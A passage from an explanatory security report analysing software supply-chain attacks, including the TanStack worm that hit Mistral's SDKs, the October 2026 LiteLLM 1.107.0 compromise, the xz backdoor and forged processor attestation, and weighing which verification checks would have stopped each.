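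Level 3 does require that. The TanStack attack violated each of its isolation rules, and SLSA says a service that met those rules would have stopped the attack at the cache. SLSA also says the standard doesn't cover whether a workflow's triggers are safe, so the mistake that let the attackers in was outside its scope.

This is accurate, but it does little to help a user who installed the package after seeing a valid statement. SLSA also states that no policy on the resulting statement can make up for malicious code inside the pipeline, because the statement will be accurate.

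#### What could have exposed it

Rebuilding the same commit on separate machines would probably have revealed the tampering. The rebuild wouldn't have used the altered cache, so the result would have differed from the published package.

The workflow's records also contained a clue, because both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. A test step caught a problem, but only after the stolen token had published the packages. Normal verification tools don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. The company can add this test to its import machine with little effort, though a more careful attacker would let the run finish normally.

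SLSA's newer Source Track, which records who reviewed a commit and whether branch protection was on, wouldn't have helped much here. The release came from a genuine commit on the main branch, and the malicious code entered through the cache.

Attackers can also enter the pipeline through build tools. Five days before the March attack on LiteLLM, attackers rewrote Git tags for a GitHub component that runs the Trivy scanner so that the tags pointed to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The company should therefore use full commit IDs to pin the tools that build its manifest, as strictly as it pins the packages listed in it.

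### How the attack reached Mistral

The TanStack malware was a self-spreading worm that led to malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the software development kits (SDKs) that programs use to contact models from the French AI developer Mistral.

Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to an affected developer's device and found no impact on its own infrastructure. The attackers published nine malicious versions of three npm packages and one malicious version of the Python package, 2.4.6. The npm versions didn't work because they tried to run a missing file. On Linux, as soon as a program imported the malicious Python package, the package downloaded a second program that collected credentials in the background. Both sets of packages were online for roughly three hours during the night of 11 May.

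The case shows why a package manifest needs to be backed by checks on the host. A lock file written that night would have listed the malicious wheel's digest, so the wheel would have passed verification. The second program was not on any manifest, because it arrived only when the first one ran. It was named `transformers.pyz`, so on an AI server it could easily be mistaken for part of Hugging Face's Transformers library.

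Linux's IMA might have missed it too. The malware ran the file by passing it to Python as an argument, and Nicholas Wang found in tests that IMA measured only the interpreter when a file was run this way. Blocking the server's internet access would have been more effective, because the download would have failed.

LiteLLM announced that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package.

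### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

Two weeks later, LiteLLM made the mistake that led to its second attack of the year. A configuration file committed to one of its public repositories on 27 May contained the master key to a server that managed coding agents. In LiteLLM's root cause analysis, Wang says that staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

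The agent server used a GitHub token to submit code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's rights. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before they change sensitive settings, but this check doesn't apply to programs that use this kind of token. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the server and took the token.

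From then on, the attacker could change any of LiteLLM's repositories. They ran workflows that collected stored secrets, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers. They then proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from a different repository, but couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change. The new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen.

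The remaining safeguard was LiteLLM's usual rule that a special account tied to one device in its office had to approve each release. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang admits that someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, although that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

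The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI files were frozen by 13:23. The malicious container images stayed available until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and staff had to wake the people with access to the registry. Socket published a warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41, while the images were still available.

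The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that Wiz based its figure of about 49,000 PyPI downloads on data from the download-tracking service ClickPy. It also reports that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use.

#### What early reports got wrong

For the first two days, LiteLLM had a different theory of how the attacker got in, described in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Staff had found an unexpected user account on an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. They had also seen cases where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a user's GitHub token in a response that LiteLLM then logged. They suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw to reach those logs.

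The root cause analysis of 23 October replaces this theory and attributes the break-in to the unrevoked master key. Upgrading LiteLLM or removing tokens from its logs therefore wouldn't have kept the attacker out. Some details, such as the attacker's use of a third account to delete workflow records, appear only in the early reports and deserve more caution.

#### Checking a machine without starting Python

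*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Microsoft researchers Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), describes malware that ran through Python's startup files, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists two of the files to look for, `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`.

An engineer who runs `pip show litellm` to find the installed version starts the malware again, because pip is a Python program. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line before running pip. It is safer still to mount the disk or container image on another machine and compare its files with the manifest from there.

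### Which checks would have stopped version 1.107.0

#### A source-repository policy

The result depends on which repository the policy covers. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM had published its releases through a separate private repository since the March attack. A rule that accepted only the release workflow in that repository would have let version 1.107.0 through, because the attacker had changed that workflow. The container image would also have passed a check against LiteLLM's public key, because the pipeline had signed it.

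The build records for the container image listed `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source, according to Help Net Security. A program that accepted only the exact name `BerriAI/litellm` would have refused the image, but a person skimming the record could easily miss the hyphen.

Checking only the repository's name would have worked only because the attacker used another repository. With an owner's rights, the attacker could have put the malicious code on a branch of the real repository. LiteLLM's developers might have noticed it there, but the name check would have accepted it. The policy should therefore also require the source commit to match the public release tag.

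#### Rebuilding from the public tag

A rebuild would have exposed the attack. The official source tag for version 1.107.0 contained no malware, so a package built from it wouldn't have included the malicious startup files.

Many legitimate rebuilds differ from the published file because of a different compiler version, so the packages wouldn't have needed to match exactly. But a different compiler version doesn't normally add a startup file, so an engineer who compared only the lists of files in the two packages would have had good reason to hold back the release. To prevent the installation, the import machine would have had to finish this comparison before any server could get the package.

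Checking GitHub for a matching release is quicker and would have exposed the March versions, which had none. In October, however, there was a matching tag with clean code. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that someone who audited only the source repository would have missed the malware.

#### Pinned digests

A lock file from before 21 October would have kept the malicious package out, because it would have specified an older version. A company that regenerated its lock file during the 104 minutes before PyPI froze the release could have recorded the malicious version and its correct digest.

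Download figures give a rough idea of how many installations had some protection. From the upload at 11:39 to Wiz's quarantine time of 13:20, people downloaded the malicious version about 485 times a minute. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 2,300 a minute:

`49,000 ÷ 101 = 485 a minute, and 485 ÷ 2,282 = 21%`

The same calculation for March gives about 46%. Both attacks happened at a similar time of day, so the drop suggests that more users had pinned their versions or set a waiting period since March. This is only weak evidence, because the two counts come from different sources.

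Pinning matters even more for container images. The malicious image was available under four tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`, which are meant to point to a new image with each release. Finding `latest` in a configuration file therefore doesn't show which image ran. Menow recommends comparing the launch history with the image digests that LiteLLM published. A server that started its image by digest would have kept the old image, and its staff could have ruled out the malicious one in minutes.

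#### PyPI's warnings

PyPI's new security tab went live in November, too late to warn anyone in October. It might have shown nothing unusual anyway, because the attacker uploaded the files through LiteLLM's real workflow. This release would have looked the same as earlier ones if those had provenance statements, and if they had none, the tab wouldn't have warned about lost provenance.

If the release had included a SLSA provenance statement that recorded the lookalike repository, the warning about a change of repository could have appeared, but only on the web page.

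A waiting period of a day would have been cheaper than any of these checks and would have kept the release out.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, according to updates to its incident post. Users then had to decide whether to accept a new key from a GitHub organisation that an attacker had controlled two days earlier. Someone who had stolen an owner's token could also have published a new key. On 30 October, LiteLLM reported that GitHub now marked the commit with the new key as verified, and it added the key's fingerprint (a short digest for comparing keys) to the post. This gives users a second place to check the key, though the same company runs both.

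On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it had switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This removes the stored key, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the real workflow would have obtained a valid certificate for the malicious image.

LiteLLM also opened a private registry on 12 November, according to LiteLLM's list of posts. It plans to deliver fixes for the most severe flaws there first, so that customers can upgrade before attackers study the public patch (LiteLLM, October 2026). But until the patch is public, outsiders can't rebuild the private version from public source, so customers lose the check that would have exposed the October release.

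The more important weakness was that one token could turn off every restriction in GitHub. LiteLLM promised further changes in a post on 30 October, and on 23 November it reported that Trail of Bits had helped harden the software. The company with the eight-GPU server can use its two offline signatures to keep final approval of its own releases outside GitHub, as long as the signers check each release and don't approve it out of habit.

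### Malicious source code

If the malicious code is in the official source, rebuilding from that source reproduces the malware. The provenance statement will list the correct repository and commit, and every independent rebuilder can get the same digest.

The attack on the xz compression tool came close to this. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became one of the project's maintainers. In early 2024, the account released two versions with a backdoor. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The part that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, so comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed that part.

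A more patient attacker could have put the activating code in the repository too, and then only people who read the code or noticed the program's behaviour could have detected it.

Requiring a second reviewer makes such an attack harder. SLSA's Source Track can record that the review took place, but not whether the reviewer understood the change or whether the same person controlled both accounts. The company can't review all the open-source code on its server to this standard, but it can concentrate on code that runs next to the weights or the signing keys and use isolation to limit the damage from the rest.

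### Forged evidence from secure processors

Remote attestation depends on a secret key held inside the processor. In 2025, several research teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat some of the processor's protections. One attack, TEE.fail, affected the most recent server generation. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published it in October and used it to extract secret keys from protected software on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys that sign remote attestation reports.

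With such a key, an attacker can write a report that matches the manifest exactly while the server runs different software. The verifier accepts the report because its signature is valid and its nonce is correct. The researchers also showed that this can undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections.

Intel and AMD both replied that their technology isn't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it had no plans to release mitigations. A complete fix probably needs new hardware, since the weakness is in how the processors encrypt their memory. Customers should ask their vendor whether newer processors fix the weakness, and shouldn't assume that a firmware update has done so.

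How much this matters depends on who can reach the server. If the company keeps its server in a locked room, an attacker must first get into the room or recruit an employee. If it rents a server, the provider's technicians have physical access, and the company relies on the provider's guards and procedures for protection it may have thought the chip provided. The risk is greatest on a network of anonymous GPU owners, where the attacker may own the machine and can work on it for as long as they like.

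A second vendor's root of trust can expose a forged report, as in Apple's design for Google's servers, unless the attacker has broken both roots. A list of approved machines also helps, because a key extracted from a second-hand processor won't belong to any machine on the list. But if someone extracts a key from an approved machine, the list doesn't help until someone discovers the theft and the vendor or the company revokes the key. Better reference values can't expose a forged report, because the forger copies them.
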